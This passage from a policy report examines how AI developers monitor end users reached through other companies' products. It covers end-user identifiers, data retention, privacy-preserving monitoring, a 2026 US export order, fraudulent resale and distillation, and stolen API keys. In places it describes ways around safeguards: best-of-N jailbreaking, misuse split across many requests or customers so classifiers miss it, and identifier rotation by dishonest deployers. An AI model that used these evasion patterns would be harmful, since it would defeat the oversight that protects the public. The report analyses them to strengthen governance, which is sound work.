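| One stable code per student | Three users with ten prompts each | Yes | Ben |
| No code | One account with these 30 prompts and all the builder's other traffic | Only if it could pick out Ben's prompts | Everyone who uses the builder's bots |
| One code for the tutor's whole bot | One user with 30 prompts | Perhaps, but Ben's prompts are mixed with the others' | Ana, Ben and Chloe |
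| A new code at each login | Fifteen users with two prompts each | Probably not | Ben, until he next logs in |

All of these problems can occur in practice. OpenRouter routes requests to many developers' models, and its guide *User Tracking* warns that requests without a code share a single identity for the whole account. If a developer blocks that identity because one person misused the model, everyone on the account can lose access. A shared code is likely when the tutor runs the login system, because the builder may then know only which bot a prompt came from.

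Codes often change in products that people can try without logging in. For these users, OpenAI lets customers send a code for the session instead of the person, so someone who can start new sessions at will can appear as a new user each time.

Software between the customer and the developer can also change the codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel's routing service passes a customer's code to OpenAI's or Anthropic's field, even when the model runs on another company's cloud. For one type of request, the service cuts codes off after 64 characters. If a customer's codes all began with the same 64 characters, its users would all end up with the same code.

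Even a stable code normally identifies a person only within one customer's product. If Ben also used a rival builder's bot, that builder would probably give him a different code. The developer could link his use of the two bots if both builders hashed the same email address in the same way, but not if they used their own internal user numbers.

When customers do send stable codes, OpenAI can block one end user without suspending the customer. It may start by delaying an answer while it runs more checks. If OpenAI is highly confident that the person broke its rules, it blocks the code from its models and currently cannot reverse the block. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally come with a new code.

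According to its guidance, OpenAI may currently restrict or block codes linked to suspicious biology or chemistry activity, so a scam might not lead to this kind of block. OpenAI also warns any organisation whose traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, and ends the whole organisation's access to the model if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days.

Anthropic leaves more of this work to its customers, advising them to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. Its guidance does not describe a way for Anthropic to block a single code. However, Vercel names Anthropic among the developers that can act against one abusive user rather than against all of a customer's traffic. Anthropic may therefore be able to do this, but a customer relying only on its guidance could not count on it.

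### What classifiers miss in a single request

Classifiers work even if the developer knows nothing about the end user, because they examine the text. They also work without long-term storage, since they can check a request as it arrives. But some kinds of misuse are hard to recognise from one request.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that processes only the successful version may not detect the hundreds of failed attempts before it. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks, most of which a legitimate programmer might request. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes another example, in which someone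 asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one.

The developer can find such patterns only if it keeps requests for a while and can tell which ones came from the same person. If its logs lacked end-user identifiers, it would have all of Ben's prompts but might not know that one person wrote them. It also needs the logs themselves, because identifiers alone would show that a person had returned but not what they had asked before.

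Attackers can also use an honest customer's account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. The developer then sees the account key of a reputable company that doesn't know about the misuse. Anthropic argues that it can hardly detect this without monitoring the account's traffic for abnormal behaviour.

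### Who keeps the requests, and for how long?

Many businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Under section F.1 of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, however, its right to keep and review requests to its most capable models, the Covered Models, "supersedes" any promise of zero retention.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. Its staff cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

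Other services have different rules. The table compares those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* set out for some of their main services.

| Service | What the developer or host stores | Maximum period | Who can avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may contain prompts and answers | 30 days, with exceptions | Customers that OpenAI approves |
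| Anthropic's Covered Models | All prompts and answers | Usually 30 days | Eligible customers, under a temporary arrangement |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier flags them | 90 days | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
| Other developers' "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Projects that the model's developer approves |
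| OpenAI's proprietary models on Amazon Bedrock | Requests that a classifier flags | 30 days | Eligible customers, on request |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | All requests and answers | 30 days | Customers that Anthropic or AWS offers the temporary arrangement |

For Google's ordinary models, exemption from prompt logging depends on the customer's contract. If a small company accepts Google Cloud's online terms, Google may log its suspicious prompts and have staff read them. A company with a master agreement, a signed contract that large organisations often use instead, is exempt by default, however many outsiders use its product.

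Some of the largest enterprises may be the least observed, because they are more likely to have master agreements and have the lawyers and purchasing power to negotiate zero retention. If they also run popular apps, a few exemptions can cover a large share of end users. Suppose 5% of a developer's customers are exempt from logging but serve 80% of its end users. The developer's logs would cover only 20% of the people using the model, even though it could truthfully say that it logs 95% of its customers.

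Customers exempt from logging can still be monitored. Google runs classifiers on their traffic, and a bank with a master agreement is not automatically exempt from the stricter rules for Advanced AI. Large companies are also more likely to have security teams that can monitor their own users. OpenAI relies on this when it approves zero retention, since it makes those customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. OpenAI then has less evidence to check whether they do.

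Anthropic's temporary exemption for Fable partly accounts for customers redeploying the model. It offers eligible customers zero retention for "their own internal business applications" until Anthropic finishes introducing a new monitoring system. This seems to mean that a bank could use the exemption for its analysts but not for its public app. However, Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude extend the option to their own eligible business customers. A law firm that uses Claude through a legal research tool might have zero retention without a direct contract with Anthropic.

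### What reaches the developer through a cloud host

Developers used to see even less of end users when a cloud host ran their models. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and answers for every earlier model on Bedrock stayed within AWS's systems.

This changed in June 2026, when AWS began requiring customers to turn on a setting called "provider data share" before they could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to InfoQ, the setting sends prompts and answers to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days with human review. Google Cloud also requires customers to share data with Anthropic to use those two models.

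Anthropic gives a different account in its retention guidance, where it says that retained data from Bedrock "stays in AWS" and that data from Google's platform stays in Google Cloud. These accounts may be compatible if Anthropic's software examines the data on the cloud company's servers. Google Cloud says that both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to investigate the logs. The arrangement on Bedrock may also have changed since the launch. Customers cannot easily tell from these documents exactly what Anthropic's staff can see, or where.

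The newer rules for Covered Models would not apply if the builder used an older Claude model on Bedrock. Anthropic suggests that Bedrock customers store prompts and answers in their own private storage for evaluation. If the builder did this, it could investigate a student's scam itself. Otherwise, it might have no record of the conversation.

### Monitoring without reading the prompts

Retention conflicts with the reasons many enterprises wanted zero retention. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and a law firm's may contain privileged documents. Channel Insider quotes a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the retention policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

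OpenAI answered with Private Safety Processing, announced on August 19, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as an alternative to Anthropic's 30-day rule. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, the customer's prompts and answers stay in storage the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests there. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the problem's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

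OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff cannot read the flagged conversation. A customer that thinks the alert is wrong can send OpenAI the relevant text in an appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, the exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

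By November, OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option for customers with zero retention, provided they set up their own storage and met other technical requirements. OpenAI also reserved a stronger power, Safety Retention, to investigate or prevent severe risks. After notifying a customer in writing, it can withdraw zero retention for particular models, then keep and read the requests its classifiers flag. This notice is fair to honest customers, but it would also alert a dishonest customer, who could then stop or move elsewhere.

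Businesses had asked for this kind of control. Sunil Agrawal, chief information security officer of the software company Glean, said that enterprise adoption of AI "depends solely on customer control of data" (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

Anthropic soon took a similar approach. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company was introducing protections it considered equivalent to zero retention that still let it police malicious use. The system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer,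 whose staff investigate, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from the autumn. Its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace in a zero data retention* says that organisations still have to turn on 30-day retention to use Covered Models unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

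Both systems suit a company whose employees use the model internally. If a bank's software flags an employee who appears to be planning a cyberattack, the bank knows who the employee is and has a strong reason to investigate. It can also see confidential details that it could not legally share with Anthropic.

The arrangement is less reassuring if the customer is the problem. If FoloToy had used such a system, the full alerts about its teddy bear would have gone to FoloToy. OpenAI would still have received a category and a severity rating, and could have suspended the company on that basis. But it would have needed FoloToy's cooperation to read the conversations, and FoloToy had an interest in playing them down.

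Customers that sell products built on the model may also prefer to hide their users from the developer. In a testimonial on Anthropic's announcement, Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, welcomed an arrangement in which "customer data and identities never leave our side". This protects Cognition's clients, but Anthropic must rely more on Cognition to find any client who misuses the product.

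Misuse spread across several customers is even harder to detect. If Ben sent his ten prompts through bots from ten unrelated companies, each company might store only one of them, and no single company's records would show the scam. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite attackers who work across several accounts as a reason for better monitoring, but their announcements do not explain how the new systems would compare requests held by different customers under different keys.

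### How these tools fare against different adversaries

In September 2026, Ansari published a review of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including logging, account identification, output filters, rate limits and ways to switch a model off. Ansari tried to judge how well they would hold up against people who want to defeat them. The review considered adversaries in four roles: the model's developer, the deployer that serves it to others, the end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it. Adversaries in each role could have low, medium or high capability, making twelve combinations.

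For each combination, Ansari rated each mechanism adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. Coverage was best against end users with low capability, where Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate. Ansari rated none adequate against a deployer with the capability of a state. Excluding "not applicable", about a quarter of all the ratings were "adequate" (38 of 154).

The most relevant mechanism here is identifying accounts and tracing their requests. It was adequate against two kinds of adversary, partly effective against two, inadequate against two, and not applicable to the other six. This seems plausible, since an account key and a log would probably be enough to find a careless scammer but not a skilled one who uses stolen credentials.

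These ratings are judgements, not measurements of performance. Ansari also rated each mechanism's readiness from 1 (already deployable) to 4 (speculative), using research papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS. A mechanism gets a 1 if a major provider has the basic technology in commercial use, so a logging system could earn the best score even if it caught very little misuse. When the evidence was uncertain, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

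Ansari asked a second person to rate the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. They agreed on five, and the second person rated the other two one point less ready. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it (1 would be perfect agreement). With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could have changed either number considerably. The check did not cover the ratings against adversaries, so it doesn't show whether another expert would have agreed with those.

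Some of the evidence is out of date. Ansari reports that Google keeps logs for 60 days under its Advanced AI addendum, but the addendum now gives a limit of 30 days. Ansari used copies of the companies' documentation saved on May 22, and Google last modified the addendum on July 30, so Google may have shortened the period in between.

Few customers have the resources of a state, so most would be easier to catch than Ansari's most capable deployer. But even ordinary customers assign their own end-user identifiers. A dishonest customer could give each prompt a new identifier, or mix a scammer's prompts with those of honest students. The developer might notice an app with a million users who each sent one prompt, but a more careful customer could invent identifiers that looked like normal use.

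## What happened when access had to be limited in practice?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models. To block only those people, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every end user, including people using the models through its customers' products. It did not know this, so it switched both models off for everyone.

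### Almost three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

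On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that the letter covered both sending a model abroad and releasing it to a foreign national. The law calls the second a deemed export, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

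Lutnick worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

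Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether Amazon's finding justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. The administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

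The models became available again in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

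Members of both parties questioned how the government had reached its decision. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem and whether other public models had the same capability. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

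### What Anthropic knew about its users

Anthropic said it shut off all access because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Removing one organisation was much easier, because Anthropic had a contract with it and knew which account to close. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, had joined Glasswing when Anthropic expanded the programme in early June. US officials objected to what they saw as SK Telecom's links to China, and the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access. Anthropic complied at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

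But knowing who a customer was did not settle whether it was acceptable. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. US officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom denied having any China connections. According to a Washington Post story summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the episode had damaged the administration's confidence in Anthropic before the June 12 letter.

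Anthropic was also introducing identity checks at the time, and some people guessed that it would use them to let only Americans back in. On June 8, four days before the order, it had updated its privacy policy to let it ask for a government-issued identity document "in certain circumstances". Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* traces the plan back to December, when Anthropic announced that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18, and April, when it announced that an outside company, Persona, would check some users' documents against a live selfie. An Anthropic engineer said the new policy applied to a small subset of users and had nothing to do with the Fable or Mythos releases.

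These checks would not have solved the problem. Most American states do not put citizenship on a driving licence, and foreigners on a visa can get one. A passport does show citizenship, but the new policy did not take effect until July 8, a week after Fable 5 returned. The checks were also for people who use Claude directly. The traveller using the booking assistant has no Claude account, so Anthropic could not have asked them for identification.

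Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, says that if Anthropic had already collected citizenship details from its own customers and subscribers, it could have tried to show the government that it was able to bar foreigners selectively. It adds that getting the companies that host or resell Anthropic's models, and then their customers, to apply the same rule would have been harder.

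### What the companies in between did

Cloud hosts could shut off a model completely without knowing anything about its end users. Anthropic asked AWS to remove both models for all users in all regions, according to the AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS left Anthropic's other models running.

The shutdown also reached products built on the model. GitHub added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 9 and planned to offer it in code editors, on its website and in its phone apps. On June 12, GitHub (2026) suspended it in all of them. Copilot is a case of permitted redeployment, since programmers deal with GitHub and may have no agreement with Anthropic. They still lost access because Copilot needs a running model to answer their prompts. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model from people it has no agreement with far more reliably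 than it can impose a contract term on them.

Unlike most intermediaries, GitHub knew where it was using Fable 5. Other companies may have had to search for it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for any tool or automated agent that might still send requests to either model, including software that switches to the latest model automatically. It also told them to check whether a supplier could keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the business intervened. Forrester recommended that companies ask software suppliers for a list of the AI models in their products. An enterprise customer that needs such a list cannot tell its own users, or a regulator, which model those users are using.

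The interruption probably did limited damage. Forrester noted that most enterprises had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products, since it had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but so soon after launch, that is more likely the number of people who could have used it than the number who had.

When the controls ended, Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on in its own products first and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock again on July 1.

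### Could an approved customer serve outsiders?

Between June 26 and June 30, only organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter lifted the licence requirement for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The passage does not mention the customers of approved organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

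If an approved bank had put Mythos 5 into its public app, the exemption for employees would not have covered a Canadian who used the app. An American in the United States would not have needed an exemption, but an American abroad might have, because the order also covered sending the model outside the country. The bank would therefore have had to find out each user's nationality and perhaps location, which Anthropic could not do on June 12. Anthropic's own terms for Mythos partners might have ruled out such an app anyway.

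It is also unclear whether the Canadian would have received an export at all. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has relied. In them, the export bureau concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. Mayer Brown nevertheless warns that, on a broad reading of the June 12 letter, a company might need a licence to let foreigners use its AI product remotely. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

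OpenAI accepted a similar list for GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 26, it released the model only to a few partners that it had disclosed to the government, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (2026), went further and described the roughly 20 partners as approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name them. Bloomberg reported that they accessed the model through Amazon Bedrock, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

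OpenAI does not appear to have published a special rule on whether these partners could serve outsiders. Its help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* says that each organisation's existing agreement governs its use of the preview, and refers questions about a proposed use to the customer's account representative. OpenAI's ordinary business terms let customers build products for end users, so they would have allowed a partner on those terms to offer Sol to the public while the list still had only 20 names. However, the partners' individual agreements are private, and a representative may have told them not to.

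The preview lasted 13 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the government's approval, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process a "collaborative back and forth", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had said from the start that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

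AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models. Her complaint was about political favour, but "company by company" also describes what the government knew. It had lists of companies, and to learn who was typing prompts, it would have had to ask each one whether it had opened the model to others. In August, senators asked the administration for its standards on limiting access to advanced models, in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

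### How much does the deadline explain?

If Anthropic had 90 minutes on a Friday evening, it could have done little except switch the models off. With a few weeks' notice, it could have asked enterprise customers to attest that only Americans in the United States would use the models. Some customers could have attested to this reliably. A defence contractor, for example, already has to know which of its employees are foreign nationals. Forrester also considers it far easier for a company to control access for its employees than for its customers. So the deadline probably explains why Anthropic cut off customers that used the models only internally.

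More time would have helped much less with the booking assistant. The travel company would have had to ask every traveller for proof of citizenship, store it securely and block anyone who refused. Many travellers would have gone to another website.

The events of the next two weeks fit this explanation. Lutnick's first concession exempted both the American and the foreign employees of approved organisations, so the organisations did not have to separate them. His second removed the restriction altogether. Anthropic never brought the models back with a nationality filter during this time. This is only weak evidence that it could not have built one, because it was trying to get the order lifted and had little reason to spend those weeks on a system to comply with it.

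The episode is also weaker evidence about intermediaries than it first appears, because Anthropic did not know the nationality of even its own subscribers, who paid it directly. It would probably have had to shut Fable 5 down even if no customer had redeployed it. An order to block one named person would have been a better test, because Anthropic could have searched its own accounts for that person but would have needed its customers' help to find them in anyone else's app.

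The government eventually let Anthropic bring Fable back without restricting who could use it. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and government testers examined both the old and new safeguards. The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but it works the same way whether a request comes from a subscriber or from a stranger using another company's app. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models when explaining why the controls were withdrawn. Anthropic had also promised to cooperate more closely with the government on future releases, so the classifier may not have been the only reason for lifting the controls.

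### Resellers and copied models

In June, Anthropic was trying to keep out people who had gained access through authorised routes. It has also had to deal with people who were never supposed to have access.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic accused the companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

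According to Anthropic, such companies get access through proxy services, which open many accounts and resell access to them. If Anthropic bans one account, the service moves the traffic to another. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic had not agreed to serve these end users, and some may not have known that their supplier was breaking its contract.

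The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which one busy programmer could produce. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared network addresses and similar prompts, and by exchanging information with other companies. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

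Anthropic responded with new detection tools and shared technical information about the campaigns with other developers and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic itself attributed the campaigns to the three companies, and it competes with them. But a developer can measure the volume of traffic well from its own records.

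### Stolen keys and a supplier's access

In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using the account keys of paying customers to generate content that broke its rules. The keys gave access to OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The customers were real businesses, some of them American, so better vetting of applicants would not have prevented the misuse.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. It accused them of using stolen keys and software for getting around the models' safeguards, and of selling that access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the group had collected keys that customers had left publicly exposed. Users had made, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without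 their consent. Microsoft cancelled the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, but about five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit.

Outsiders may also have reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using an early version since the day Anthropic announced it, about two weeks before. One of them reportedly had access through work for a contractor. According to Bloomberg's source, the group was curious about the model and did not use it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm every detail of Bloomberg's account.

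A separate, later rumour that Mythos had broken into the US National Security Agency grew out of an authorised security exercise on government networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

### Which safeguard fits which failure?

The table compares these cases by how people outside the developer's direct customers got access.

| Case | How did they get access? | Who noticed a problem? | What might have worked? |
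|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot | Permitted redeployment | Amazon's researchers, who found a weakness in the model itself, not misuse by Copilot's users | Citizenship checks by GitHub, if nationality was the right test |
| Resale of Claude | Breach of contract by account holders | Anthropic, from patterns across accounts | Stricter identity checks and linking related accounts |
| Azure keys | Theft from customers | Microsoft, from the content | Keys that work only from the customer's own systems, and alerts for unusual use |
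| Mythos through a supplier | Reported misuse of a contractor's access | Bloomberg, from a source | Access limited to named staff on approved devices |

Flow-down, which requires customers to pass Anthropic's rules on to their own users, would not have helped with most of these failures. A proxy service that lies to open 20,000 accounts will not pass the rules on, and a thief never agreed to a contract.

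Identity checks would make resale more expensive, but a reseller can pay real people to open accounts in their own names. Anthropic would then have to notice that hundreds of apparently separate customers behave alike. The customer often has the best chance of preventing key theft, since it decides where its programmers store the keys. The developer or cloud host can reduce the damage from a stolen key by refusing requests from unfamiliar places, but this would work less well if the thief had also broken into the customer's systems.

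A ban on redeployment would have kept Fable 5 out of Copilot, where nobody had alleged misuse. It would not have stopped people from using the stolen Azure keys, and the proxy services were already breaking a ban on resale.

All these cases became known because something exposed them. The copying campaigns sent millions of requests, the Azure group made images that obviously broke the rules, and somebody told a reporter about Mythos. A small reseller with 30 discreet customers, or an employee who lets a friend use a work account, might never be noticed. Developers also choose which incidents to publish, and a company whose keys have been stolen has little reason to announce it. The public record is therefore not enough to determine how often access limits fail, or whether theft is more common than unauthorised resale.

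## Who answers for a customer's customers in AI law and in banking?

If a business builds a harmful product on another company's model, lawmakers have to decide which company should have prevented the harm. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States put most safety duties on the developer and far fewer on the businesses between it and the end user. None of them requires the developer to know who the end users are. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades because they routinely move money for other banks' customers, and their regulators have had to decide how much a bank must know about those customers.

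### Provider, downstream provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI systems, such as chatbots, and the general-purpose models inside them, such as Claude. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines a provider as a person or organization that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, for payment or free. A downstream provider supplies a system that contains a model, which may be another company's. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the model and the system can have different providers, each with its own duties.

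In the tutor's chain, Anthropic is the provider of the model. The downstream provider could be the builder, which wrote most of the software, or the tutor, who offers the chatbot under their own name. A school that gave the chatbot to its teachers would be a deployer. A student who uses it for homework is none of these, so the Act imposes no duties on the student.

Selling a model only to businesses does not exempt it from the EU AI Act. A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use, and the Act's preamble lists APIs as one way to do this.

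Article 53 requires the developer to give businesses that intend to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. This must include, among other things, the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and its acceptable use policy. Article 53 does not require the builder to tell Anthropic in return what it has built, who its tutors are or how many students they have.

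Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model against attacks, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The assessment must cover risks from the model's use, so a developer can't leave out a risk just because it arises in a customer's product.

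A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. One possible safeguard is to limit API access to vetted users and widen it as monitoring provides more evidence. Developers can instead filter prompts, train the model to refuse, or combine several methods. "Vetted users" could mean the businesses that hold accounts or the people who type the prompts. But under the code, safeguards should also suit the way a developer distributes its model, so vetting only the account holders would be hard to defend if they can open the model to anyone. The code also says developers should make it easier for downstream providers and users to report serious incidents to them.

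These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the customer takes over the duties

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams or sort job applications. Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

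Suppose the tutor adapts the essay chatbot to mark a school's final exams. If the builder was the chatbot's original provider, the tutor replaces it as provider and takes on duties such as managing risks, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. According to the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, the builder must still supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give the tutor access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

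A separate paragraph covers Anthropic as the model's supplier. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. It has no similar opt-out for a company that sells a general-purpose model. Anthropic could instead forbid high-risk uses in its contract, but it would then have to detect customers who ignored the ban.

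The amendments come from the "Digital Omnibus on AI", Regulation 2026/1744, which also postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI. For uses such as marking exams, they now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, they start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

A customer rarely takes over the duties for the model itself. CMS explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a business that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is large enough. The suggested threshold is one-third of the computing used to train the original, or more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. A builder that only adds instructions to each prompt does no training, so the duties for the model stay with Anthropic.

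### Selling to one business is deployment

California and New York regulate "frontier" models, which both states define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under California's law, a developer deploys such a model when it lets "a third party" use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A business customer is a third party, so a developer that sells to one company and no consumers has still deployed the model. New York's RAISE Act defines deployment the same way (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

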